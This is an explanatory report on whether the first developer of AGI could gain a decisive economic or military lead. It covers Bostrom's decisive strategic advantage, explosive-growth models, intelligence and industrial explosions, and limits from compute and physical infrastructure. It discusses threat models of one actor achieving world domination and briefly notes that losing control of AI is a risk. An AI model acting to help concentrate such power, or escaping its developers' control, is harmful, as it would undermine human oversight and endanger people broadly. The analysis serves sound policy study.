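# Whether the first to build AGI could gain a decisive economic and military lead, and how natural resources would limit it

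## What a decisive lead in AGI would mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do essentially all the cognitive work humans do, from writing software to running a laboratory. Several companies, including OpenAI in the United States and Alibaba in China, say they aim to build it. If one of them succeeds, it will probably be the only one with AGI for a while, and AI researchers, economists and security analysts disagree about what would happen then. Rivals might catch up by copying the system, buying access to it or building their own. Or the first AGI might help its owner build a better one, and then factories and weapons, so quickly that the owner's lead would grow until nobody could catch up.

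### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in ways that affect the argument. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines AGI as AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma of RAND, an American policy research organisation, assumes a much more capable AGI that can replace human labour in any kind of production. A system that met only the looser definition might not make a country's welders and miners much more productive. Forecasts of runaway growth require either the stricter definition or AGI combined with capable robots. Many writers also expect AGI to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human minds in every domain, and several of the boldest claims about AGI are really about superintelligence.

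The first mover is whichever country, bloc or company builds AGI before the others. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the Oxford research institute Forethought, rates a private company as the least likely of the three to end up ruling others, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor it and can take it over. A state project faces no stronger power at home, though foreign governments could still threaten war or withhold parts that its chip industry needs.

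The most extreme lead would be what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He defined it as "a level of technological and other advantages" great enough for "complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the same definition. An actor with this advantage may be too cautious or too decent to use it. Whether an actor has it also depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough today, and that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since a ruler may also need to be safe from attack.

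Sytsma's concept of a decisive economic advantage is narrower. It describes a state of competition in which an early lead reinforces itself. The leader's gains in productivity and income ease its own constraints and tighten the follower's, until the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in the time that matters. Sytsma sets aside large outside shocks and, like Bostrom, separates the capacity to dominate from the intention. He uses "first-mover advantage" to mean only an initial lead of limited duration. Much of the dispute is about whether that initial lead would become permanent.

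### Better AI, more output, stronger forces

A lead in AGI can mean a better system, a larger economy or a stronger military, which are easy to confuse. A better system raises output only once people and firms put it to work. Sytsma therefore tracks the quality of a bloc's AI separately from its deployment, meaning the extent to which the AI does productive work across the economy. Deployment needs chips, data centres and electricity. CNAS adds that AGI has to do particular valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, which it may not always manage. So a country with the second-best AI and far more factories could produce more goods. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill ask whether authoritarian states might lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

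Economic dominance also doesn't automatically bring military dominance. The AI researcher Paul Christiano made this point in *Superintelligence 7* (Grace 2014), part of Katja Grace's online reading group on Bostrom's book. AI seemed to him better suited to production than to war, which also takes large investments in personnel and equipment. He thought an economically dominant firm was more likely to have its assets seized by force than to start taking the world's resources without serious repercussions. A state is harder to rob because it has an army, but it too needs time to turn steel and chips into weapons.

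A country might also gain military power without first increasing its economic output. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in *The free world must prevail* (2024) that superhuman hacking alone might disable a rival's forces before AI had spread through the economy. A country whose economy outgrew all the others might never need to fight. Forethought's 2025 essay treats such growth as a separate route to a decisive strategic advantage, one that would break no international norm.

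### Growth that speeds up

An economy grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage every year. Its doubling time, the time it takes output to double, then stays fixed. The doubling time is about 23 years at 3 percent annual growth and a little over two and a half years at 30 percent, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth. If two economies grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio between their sizes stays the same. For example, if the American economy is eight times the size of the British one today and both grow at the same rate, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

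Superexponential growth is growth whose rate itself rises, so that each doubling comes quicker than the last. Forethought illustrates it with a hyperbolic formula:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Here Y₀ is starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate at any moment works out as k times current output, which means that the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose two economies neither trade nor copy from each other, the larger starts at twice the size of the smaller, and k is such that the larger takes ten years to double for the first time. The formula then gives these values:

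| Years elapsed | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
| 15 | 8 | 1.60 | 5 |
| 17.5 | 16 | 1.78 | 9 |
| 18.75 | 32 | 1.88 | 17 |

At year 20 the larger economy becomes infinite, which no real economy can do, so the formula can describe only part of an economy's path. The smaller economy follows the same curve 20 years later, so the larger one's lead in output becomes enormous even though its lead in time never changes.

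Real countries trade with and copy each other, and Forethought regards copying as the most convincing objection to its argument. It also concedes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

Those who do expect it point to two feedback loops. One is an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, software alone could drive one if doubling the research effort on algorithms, with the number of chips fixed, at least doubles the algorithms' quality. The same chips could then run twice as many digital researchers, whose work would produce the next doubling, and so on until something else limited progress. Evidence from past research doesn't rule out less than a doubling in quality, though 80,000 Hours sees a good chance of more than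 a doubling.

An industrial explosion is a rapid rise in physical output, as automated factories and robots build more factories and robots. In *The industrial explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe three stages: AI directing human workers, then fully automated physical labour, then nanotechnology. They think the amount of physical labour could eventually double in days.

An intelligence explosion might happen entirely inside one company's data centres, because anyone with enough chips can copy software in moments. An industrial explosion would also need mines, ports and suppliers, since physical plant such as smelters can't be copied that way. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) make a similar distinction within AI development, between progress in software alone and a "full-stack" explosion that also includes chip design and manufacture.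 They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company and a full-stack one to spread it over many countries and industries.

### From Bostrom to the security debate

Bostrom's argument depended largely on how fast AI would improve. If a machine went from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days or weeks, its owner would probably be the only one with such a machine, because a rival only months behind would not yet have started the same rapid improvement. Slower improvement would give rivals time to catch up.

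Grace's reading group was already examining this question in 2014. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Christiano noted that even that gain would leave the team with a modest fraction of total output, and he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its capabilities changed very fast. Another participant thought this threshold was too high, because a project that could overpower the armies of the northern hemisphere would not need to match the world economy.

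The group also argued about the American monopoly on atomic bombs after 1945, perhaps the closest historical case. One member believed that the United States could have dominated the world by striking Soviet cities in the first year. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of a huge territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and would have overrun the rest of Europe. Nobody can settle that dispute, but the United States did not attempt such a strike, and its monopoly ended in 1949. A state can therefore hold a great lead in a weapon and still let rivals catch up.

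Researchers have disagreed about whether gradual progress would rule out a decisive advantage. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that a slow takeoff would probably leave many powers competing, because rivals would have time to catch up with their own systems. In August 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued, in Sytsma's summary, that decisive advantages could emerge even under gradual, continuous progress.

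Kokotajlo granted that AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. He reasoned that in the industrial era, a great power thirty years ahead of everyone else could have beaten them all. Iron-hulled steamships, for example, made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. At the higher speed, a lead of three years, or even of under four months, should be enough. Leads of that length are common in technology, and a project that kept its discoveries secret might keep its lead, because leaks and spying would still spread them at roughly today's pace. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate in this gradual scenario at 30 percent or more.

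Kokotajlo later withdrew a central step of his argument because he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead counted in time, two measures that diverge in the table above. Two identical cars that enter a motorway ramp three seconds apart get further apart in metres as they accelerate, but they remain three seconds apart. If everyone innovates ten times faster, a three-year lead requires ten times as many secret discoveries. And if nine-tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research that its rivals can also read, its lead in time shrinks quickly. Kokotajlo still held that a short lead could be decisive, but he gave up the argument that a project could easily keep one. Whether it could would depend on how much of the important research it did itself. He guessed that having 30 percent of that research inside one corporation, at the start of a takeoff lasting several years,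 would probably be enough.

Until then the idea had circulated mostly among people who worked on AI risk. Aschenbrenner's essays recast it as a contest between the United States and China in which superintelligence gives the winner "a decisive economic and military advantage". Axios summarised the essays for general readers that June in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024). Six months later, Katzke and Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that if superintelligence really promised decisive military advantage, a race for it would raise the risk of great-power war and of losing control of the technology, and would defeat its own purpose.

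In *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) call the belief that the first to build AGI would gain a decisive lead the dominance doctrine. They note that it assumes the winner can control its own AI. They found the doctrine in company documents as well as strategy papers. For example, an Anthropic pitch to investors predicted that the companies with the best 2025/26 models would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Those models have since appeared, and rivals are still only months behind, though the prediction could still come true.

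*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises RAND has run in which participants advise a simulated National Security Advisor through an AI crisis. CNAS examined how AGI could shift power between the United States and China, and concluded in August 2026 that building it first would not automatically lead to geopolitical dominance.

### Who leads at the end of 2026

American companies lead on measured capability. On Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmark tests, the best public model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 points and the best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, with OpenAI, Google and Meta in between, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (27 November 2026). Artificial Analysis had just changed its method in a way that somewhat disadvantaged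 Chinese models, so the American lead is more certain than its size. The article estimated the lead at up to nine months. The United States also has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. The race looked closer in September, when Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quoted the analyst Samm Sacks calling the gap "narrow and fragile". Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, attributes China's strength to its dozens of strong laboratories, compared with three American frontier champions. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, replies that many accounts of China catching up mistake ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Her objection is persuasive for frontier models, but a ranking of models cannot show who would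 lead in manufacturing or weapons.

### The competing views

Some researchers expect AGI to bring explosive growth, while others think that power plants, mines and factories would hold growth back however good the software became. Some believe the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but others respond that technological leads fade as rivals copy. Aschenbrenner and others expect military dominance, possibly within months. People disagree about how fast automated factories could multiply, which minerals and fuels would run short, and who controls them. They also disagree about when a temporary lead starts to widen, and whether open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run on suitable hardware, would keep power spread out.

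## The case for explosive economic growth, and economists' doubts

A lead in AGI would become a large economic lead only if AGI made its owner's economy grow much faster. The argument that it would do so starts from an equation that economists use for ordinary growth:

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is labour, and A is technology, meaning how much output a country gets from a given amount of capital and labour. The exponent a lies between zero and one and measures how much capital contributes. If a is one third, doubling capital and labour together doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 26 percent.

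This is why a country can't keep growing fast just by saving more. Its workforce grows slowly however much it invests, so each new machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output than the last. Wear and tear grows in proportion to the number of machines, and eventually replacing worn-out machines takes all the investment. After that, growth has to come from more people or better technology.

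### Machines that can do the work

Suppose that firms could buy labour too, in the form of AI systems and robots. Investment would then increase K and L together, and twice as many machines of both kinds would produce twice as much, however many the country already had. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, describe the growth of such a stock of machines with a short equation:

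Change in K per year = sAK − dK

K now includes the AI workers and robots, s is the share of output that people reinvest, and d is the share of machines that wear out each year. A is now the yearly output per dollar of machines.

Suppose a country has machines worth $100 trillion, which produce $50 trillion of output a year. If it reinvests half of that output, it builds $25 trillion of new machines, while 8 percent of the old ones wear out. It ends the year with $117 trillion of machines, so next year's output is 17 percent higher. Growth continues at that rate, and output doubles about every four and a half years. Almost all of the extra income goes to whoever owns the machines.

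The result depends heavily on how much people save. If the country reinvested only a fifth of its output, a more typical rate in the West, it would grow by 2 percent a year, no faster than rich countries do now. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) nevertheless reach 30 percent growth at about that saving rate, because they assume that AI labour is very cheap. In their model, about $15,000 of chips and electricity does the work of an average American, and wear and tear is small enough to ignore.

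They base the price on an estimate that the human brain performs 10^15 operations a second. They also consider an estimate ten times higher, which would raise the price tenfold. At that price, their formula gives explosive growth only if people reinvest everything they produce. Chip prices have halved about every two and a half years, so further declines might offset the increase in under a decade. But the calculation also leaves out the cost of robot bodies, and an industrial robot for spot welding costs around $100,000.

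### Machines that do the research

With A fixed, the economy in the example grows quickly but never speeds up. Once the machines themselves get better, the same saving and depreciation rates produce faster and faster growth:

| Yearly output per dollar of machines (A) | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% | 4.4 years |
| 0.6 | 22% | 3.5 years |
| 0.8 | 32% | 2.5 years |
| 1.0 | 42% | 2.0 years |

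If technology improved by 2 percent a year, the country would reach 30 percent growth after about 21 years. If AI researchers raised that rate to 10 percent, it would take less than five years. People might save less as they got richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that, under standard assumptions about how people weigh the present against the future, saving would not fall fast enough to stop the acceleration.

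Automating research without automating production is much less certain to cause an explosion. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and across the American economy a 1 percent increase in research effort has eventually improved technology by only about a third of 1 percent. Suppose that AI did all the research while people still did the other work. A 1 percent improvement in technology would raise output by 1 percent, which would fund 1 percent more research. That research would improve technology by another third of 1 percent, the next round would add a ninth of 1 percent, and so on. The rounds add up to one and a half times the original improvement, so long-run growth would be only 50 percent faster than before.

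Like the software loop described earlier, this one produces explosive growth if technology improves by a larger percentage than research effort grows, so that the ratio of the two is above 1. Trammell and Korinek think this may be true of chips. Chip efficiency has doubled roughly every 18 months while the research workforce has grown a fifth as fast. This gives a ratio of about 5, provided that chipmakers benefited little from discoveries in other industries. The ratio for software also appears to be above 1. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* puts the chance that software research alone could sustain accelerating progress at about 50 percent, and gives 65 percent for chip technology and 80 percent for chip production.

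Even a loop that eventually faded could first bring a surge. Trammell and Korinek estimate that, with software as efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Such a surge might be enough to invent robots that would automate production as well.

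But 10 million virtual researchers may not increase research output in proportion to their number. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, however many researchers are available. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* makes this objection to the usual test for an explosion, which is whether algorithms have improved faster than the research effort behind them has grown. Researchers may also need information that only real factories, hospitals and customers can generate. And a company has less reason to pay for an invention if a rival's AI will make it obsolete within weeks.

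A feedback loop can also accelerate without exploding. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) uses "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time, and "self-sustaining acceleration" for progress that speeds up without any growth in the supply of human labour or chips from outside the loop. Toby Ord finds that an explosion in this strict sense is harder to achieve than recent economic models imply, and that much depends on how long each cycle of the loop takes. Growth could be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, though the difference might hardly matter to a rival trying to catch up.

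### The historical argument

World output has never grown anywhere near 30 percent in a year. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) examined whether economics gave good reason to rule out such growth before 2100. He concluded that growth that fast was plausible but far from certain.

Davidson pointed out that growth has sped up over the long run. The world economy took thousands of years to go from growing 0.03 percent a year to 0.3 percent, and only a few hundred more to reach 3 percent. A simple curve fitted to the estimates since 10,000 BCE reaches infinity by 2047. The curve shows how unusual steady growth looks against the longer record, though the date shouldn't be taken literally.

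His explanation was a loop in which new ideas raised output, higher output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. The loop stopped around 1880, when families in richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since then, output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily, by about 2 percent a year. If AI systems could take the place of the missing people, extra output would again produce extra researchers, and growth might start accelerating again.

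Data on ancient economies are poor, and the theory fits the past 140 years only if it also accounts for the change in family size. Davidson himself gave the modern record more weight when predicting the near future. The theory also implies that growth will slow this century if AI doesn't replace researchers, since slower population growth will mean fewer new researchers. He considered stagnation highly plausible too.

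### Nine objections

Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections to explosive growth and found none of them decisive. They thought regulation was unlikely to prevent such growth, because governments across most of the world would have to hold back an enormously valuable technology for decades while it kept getting cheaper to build. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England tried to contain the Industrial Revolution by forbidding skilled workers to emigrate and firms to export machinery, but smugglers took out workers, machines and blueprints. The comparison is only partly apt, because England used the machines freely at home. A country that barred AI from working unsupervised in its own hospitals and courts would slow its own growth whether or not the technology leaked.

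Automation might also arrive too gradually for explosive growth. If it eventually multiplied world output by 10,000, an even spread over 80 years would mean growth of about 12 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu think the slowest plausible transition would take 30 to 40 years. An even spread over 40 years would mean about 26 percent a year, which is still below the threshold, so their case also requires the gains to come late. They argue that this would happen because the last tasks left to people would limit the gains from automating the others.

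If AI is unreliable, people may have to keep doing more tasks themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output could rise a hundredfold if people still had to do a tenth of all tasks and AI did the rest in unlimited quantity. This assumes that tasks can replace one another about as easily as capital and labour do now. If people kept a quarter of the tasks and tasks were harder to substitute for one another, their formula gives only an eightfold rise, or 23 percent a year over a decade. They consider this case unduly pessimistic, but acknowledge that problems with controlling AI make it less far-fetched.

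Erdil and Besiroglu also thought it unlikely that land or energy would run short soon enough to matter, or that official statistics would fail to record the boom, and very unlikely that research would prove too difficult. But several unlikely objections can together raise serious doubt. If six independent objections each had a 15 percent chance of being right, the chance that all six were wrong would be only 38 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu warn against multiplying probabilities this way, because several of the objections all depend on how easily one task can substitute for another, which is unknown.

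They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. By their account, Davidson had tentatively said 30 percent, assuming sufficiently advanced AI arrives. Both numbers are judgements rather than model outputs. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) calls both reports useful as thought experiments but limited in method.

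### How much automation would be enough

Much of this debate assumed that AI would replace nearly all human work. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) modeled what would happen if it replaced only some. Their model has several research sectors, including software and chip design, and two feedback loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector helps research in the others, as when better chips run more AI systems that do research, which then write better software. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research and more chips. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

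Whether they are strong enough depends on the share of national income that goes to workers, how quickly the returns to research diminish in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs in each sector. The four economists took their figures for research returns from earlier work by Bloom and colleagues and by Ho and colleagues. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column for general readers, they report that automating 13 percent of tasks in every sector would be enough. Automating 8 percent would double the long-run growth rate.

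Thirteen percent is surprisingly low. In Erdil and Besiroglu's simpler model, which treats technology as a single sector, machines would have to account for at least 68 percent of production even after AI had taken over all research. If capital accounts for a third of production today, that means automating a little over half of what workers now do. The lower figure is probably due largely to chips, where research has been unusually productive. Davidson and colleagues find that automating a task in chip research contributes about ten times as much to explosive growth as automating a task in the production of ordinary goods.

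In one of their simulations, automating all software research and only 5 percent of tasks elsewhere sent output to infinity within six years. An economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to reach that point. All these figures depend on the assumption that plentiful AI labour can always make up for scarce human labour. Under the less optimistic assumption behind Erdil and Besiroglu's hundredfold gain, unlimited AI labour on 13 percent of tasks would produce a one-time rise in output of about a third.

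Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks matter and cite work by Jones and Tonetti (2026), in which AI-driven growth slows because extra AI workers add less and less. They respond that explosive growth could still happen if AI took over new tasks fast enough. The 13 percent threshold is therefore of little use without a forecast of how quickly automation would continue beyond it.

### Acemoglu's estimate

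Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist and Nobel laureate, expects AI to have a much smaller effect. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he explains that the productivity gain should equal the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average cost saving on those tasks. According to MIT Sloan, he thinks AI will be able to do only about 5 percent of tasks profitably within ten years. The paper's 2024 version puts the productivity gain at no more than 0.66 percent over the decade, which implies an average saving of about 13 percent on the affected tasks.

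GDP would rise somewhat more, since it also grows when firms add capital. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* puts the increase at 1.1 to 1.6 percent over the decade, about half of what the American economy normally adds in a single year. Acemoglu suspects that even his productivity figure is too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn. He expects less progress on work that depends on context and has no clear measure of success.

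Acemoglu's critics accept his multiplication but object to what it leaves out. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* argues that he dismisses AI's effect on research in a single sentence, although making research more capital-intensive could by itself double productivity growth. The formula also describes a one-off gain. Even if AI halved costs on half of all tasks, the formula would give a productivity gain of 25 percent, or about 2.3 percent a year over a decade. It leaves out machines that build more machines, so it could not produce explosive growth with any inputs.

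Acemoglu's 5 percent is also about the share of ordinary tasks that Davidson and colleagues automated in their six-year simulation. He could be right about offices and factories for the next ten years and still be wrong about growth, if AI fully automated software research and bottlenecks proved weak. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) present a model meant to bring economists and AI researchers closer together. AI-driven growth surges more easily in the model than Potlogea and Ho had expected. They see no sign that the debate is converging.

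### What the economists doubt

Acemoglu mainly doubts that AI will do most human work any time soon. He says nobody knows yet where the new tasks that people would do alongside generative AI will come from. New kinds of work also add to what must be automated. Trammell and Korinek point out that anyone who projects today's rate of automation over a fixed list of jobs may therefore badly underestimate how long full automation will take. They still expect it eventually, because people have a finite set of abilities. Even if robots never got cheaper, rising wages would one day make them worth building, though that could take a very long time.

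Someone who accepts that full automation is coming can still doubt that growth would explode. Since full automation would remove human bottlenecks, the doubt has to rest on something else, such as research that can't be hurried, regulation, customers who insist on a human nurse or musician, or a shortage of physical inputs. Trammell and Korinek find that automated production would raise growth dramatically in almost any standard model, even with a modest drag from natural resources. People who work with such models therefore mostly disagree about whether full automation will come and how soon.

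Economists as a whole have been sceptical. In the most comprehensive survey that Davidson could find in 2021, experts predicted that world output per person would grow by an average of 2.1 percent a year up to 2100, and all of them thought it 90 percent likely that growth would stay below 5 percent. But the survey showed them only the growth record of the twentieth century and did not mention advanced AI, and they rated their own expertise on the question at six out of ten. The survey also predates the current generation of AI models.

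Some economists have since become more concerned. In July 2026 more than 200 economists and technology leaders, including over a dozen Nobel laureates, signed a statement calling for urgent work on the economics of transformative AI. All four economists who made the 13 percent estimate were among the first to sign, and one of them, Korinek, now works at Anthropic's research institute. The signatories do not necessarily expect explosive growth.

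Economic data so far give little support to predictions of explosive growth. Trammell and Korinek report that growth is not rising, that any increase in capital's share of income is small and has other explanations, and that language models have brought only modest productivity gains. They add that these data can't rule out a sudden change, because an explosion that began inside AI research would hardly show in national accounts beforehand. This is a fair point, but it also means the theory hasn't yet passed any test. Davidson and colleagues suggest tracking the share of tasks that AI actually automates and the returns to research effort, either of which could change well before GDP does.

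## The view that physical infrastructure, not software, becomes the binding constraint

Even if AGI did all of an economy's thinking, the economy would still need chips to run the AGI, electricity to power the chips, and machines, buildings and materials to turn plans into goods. Some economists and energy analysts think these physical inputs would then limit output. Since a power station or a chip factory takes years to build, the country with the most infrastructure, or the one that could build it fastest, might gain the most from AGI, even if another country had built AGI first.

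### How much output cheap thinking could add

The argument depends on how easily cheap software can replace inputs that stay scarce, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. A haulage firm with ten lorries, for example, gains almost nothing from hiring a hundredth driver, because drivers can't replace lorries. If software becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to physical inputs, and firms respond by using 0.5 percent more software per unit of physical input, the elasticity is 0.5. Inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements, and firms spend a smaller share of their budget on whichever one gets cheaper. Above 1 they are substitutes, and the input that gets cheaper takes a larger share.

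Let S stand for software, including all the thinking that AI does, and P for physical inputs. With equal weights on the two and an elasticity of 0.5, the standard formula for output is:

Y = 1 / (0.5/S + 0.5/P)

If S and P both start at 1, output is also 1. If S rises a hundredfold and P doesn't change, output rises only to 1 / (0.005 + 0.5), or about 1.98. More software alone can't more than double output, because the second term stays at 0.5.

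The limit is much higher if the elasticity is closer to 1:

| Elasticity | Output with 10 times the software | Output with 100 times the software | Output with unlimited software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.69 | 5.33 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 7.47 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | No limit |

How much infrastructure limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution between software and infrastructure, not just on whether they are complements. The limit is severe at an elasticity of 0.5. At 0.9 it is so distant that it might never matter, although a hundredfold gain in software still raises output less than eightfold.

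The elasticity can also determine which of two rivals is ahead. Suppose one country has 100 units of software and 1 of physical inputs, while another has 10 units of software and 2 of physical inputs. At an elasticity of 0.5, the second country has the larger economy, producing 3.33 compared with the first's 1.98. At an elasticity of 1, the first produces 10 and the second about 4.5.

### Weak links

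Aghion, Jones and Jones built this kind of complementarity into a 2018 model of AI and growth. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, growth in the model can be limited even after machines take over nearly every task, because the economy depends on a few essential tasks in which productivity barely improves. Economists call this a Baumol effect. As productivity rises in one sector, its products get cheaper and people spend a smaller share of their income on them, so the slow sectors make up a growing share of the economy.

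Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, has since developed the idea under the name of weak links, after the saying that a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. But weak links might also make the dangers arrive sooner, because breaking just one can do great damage. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering could help someone hack the financial system.

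Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, studied American growth since the middle of the twentieth century. They found that the productivity of machines within individual tasks had grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of workers. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk the two economists gave at Princeton. They describe their figures as preliminary.

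Their projections are modest by the standards of the explosive-growth literature. In one, output is only 4 percent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion becomes detectable some time after 2100, according to *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), which traces most of the disagreement to weak links. In the fastest scenario, where everything improves as quickly as computer chips have, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts at least 30 percent by then, because its writer expects automation sooner than Jones does.

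Many of the weak links in this work are tasks that people do, such as choosing a hypothesis to test. AGI would by definition take over the cognitive ones, leaving links that are mostly physical. The historical evidence is therefore a better guide to the years before AGI than to how much the physical links would limit growth afterward, since no economy has ever had unlimited cognitive labor while everything else was scarce.

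### Whether AI research needs more chips

An intelligence explosion confined to software would avoid many of these limits at first, because it would need no new factories. It would still need compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that once AI matches expert researchers, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, with a range of 2 million to 200 million. This assumes that expert-level AI would cost about as much to run as today's systems. But AI researchers test their ideas by training experimental models, and 20 million virtual researchers would have no more chips for that than OpenAI's human staff have now.

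In 2025 Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether software could keep such an explosion going once AI had fully automated AI research. That would require the ratio of software improvement to growth in research effort to be above 1. They estimated it at 1 to 4, according to a table of published estimates in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, then found central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three branches of AI research. In two of the three, the plausible range extended below 1.

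Chan and colleagues calculate that if those central estimates held and nothing else slowed progress, AI software would be improving ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The first doubling in its quality would take four and a half months, and each later doubling would take about three-quarters as long as the one before. The calculation ignores any shortage of compute. Its estimates also come from years when laboratories were rapidly adding chips, so some of the progress attributed to software may have depended on hardware.

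In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the compute bottleneck using figures on staff, wages and computing costs at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. In their first model, this response implies an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means researchers and compute are good substitutes. If so, plentiful AI researchers could make up for a fixed stock of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully.

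Whitfill and Wu's second model assumes that a useful experiment must be close in size to the best current AI models. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing got cheaper. The laboratories' extra spending on chips therefore looks like a necessity rather than a way to save on researchers. The estimated elasticity falls to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers without extra experiments would add nothing, and a software explosion could happen only if each discovery made the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu consider that condition implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion by themselves.

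Better algorithms would not solve the problem in the second model. They would reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they would also let a laboratory train a better frontier model on the same chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments it could run would stay the same. Learning more from small experiments might help. A laboratory that could trust results from models a thousandth of the size could run a thousand times as many experiments. Chan and colleagues note that researchers already extrapolate from very small models and might get better at it, though small experiments may reveal little about what works at the largest scale.

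The data can't show which model is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every laboratory always used a third as much compute for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments rather than final training runs. An incorrect ratio wouldn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both results could be wrong. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) takes an intermediate position for research in general, with an elasticity of 1 and a weight of 0.7 on thinking. A hundredfold increase in thinking would then raise total research effort about 25-fold.

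### The 2026 estimates

A calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration. With plausible values for the other parts of the feedback loop, it would do so if each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities raised research productivity by 15 percent. One point is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Since early 2025, each point has raised productivity by at most about 9 percent. That figure relies on an estimate by Anthropic's engineers that Claude had made them four times as productive, which is probably exaggerated. The gain per point seems to be rising.

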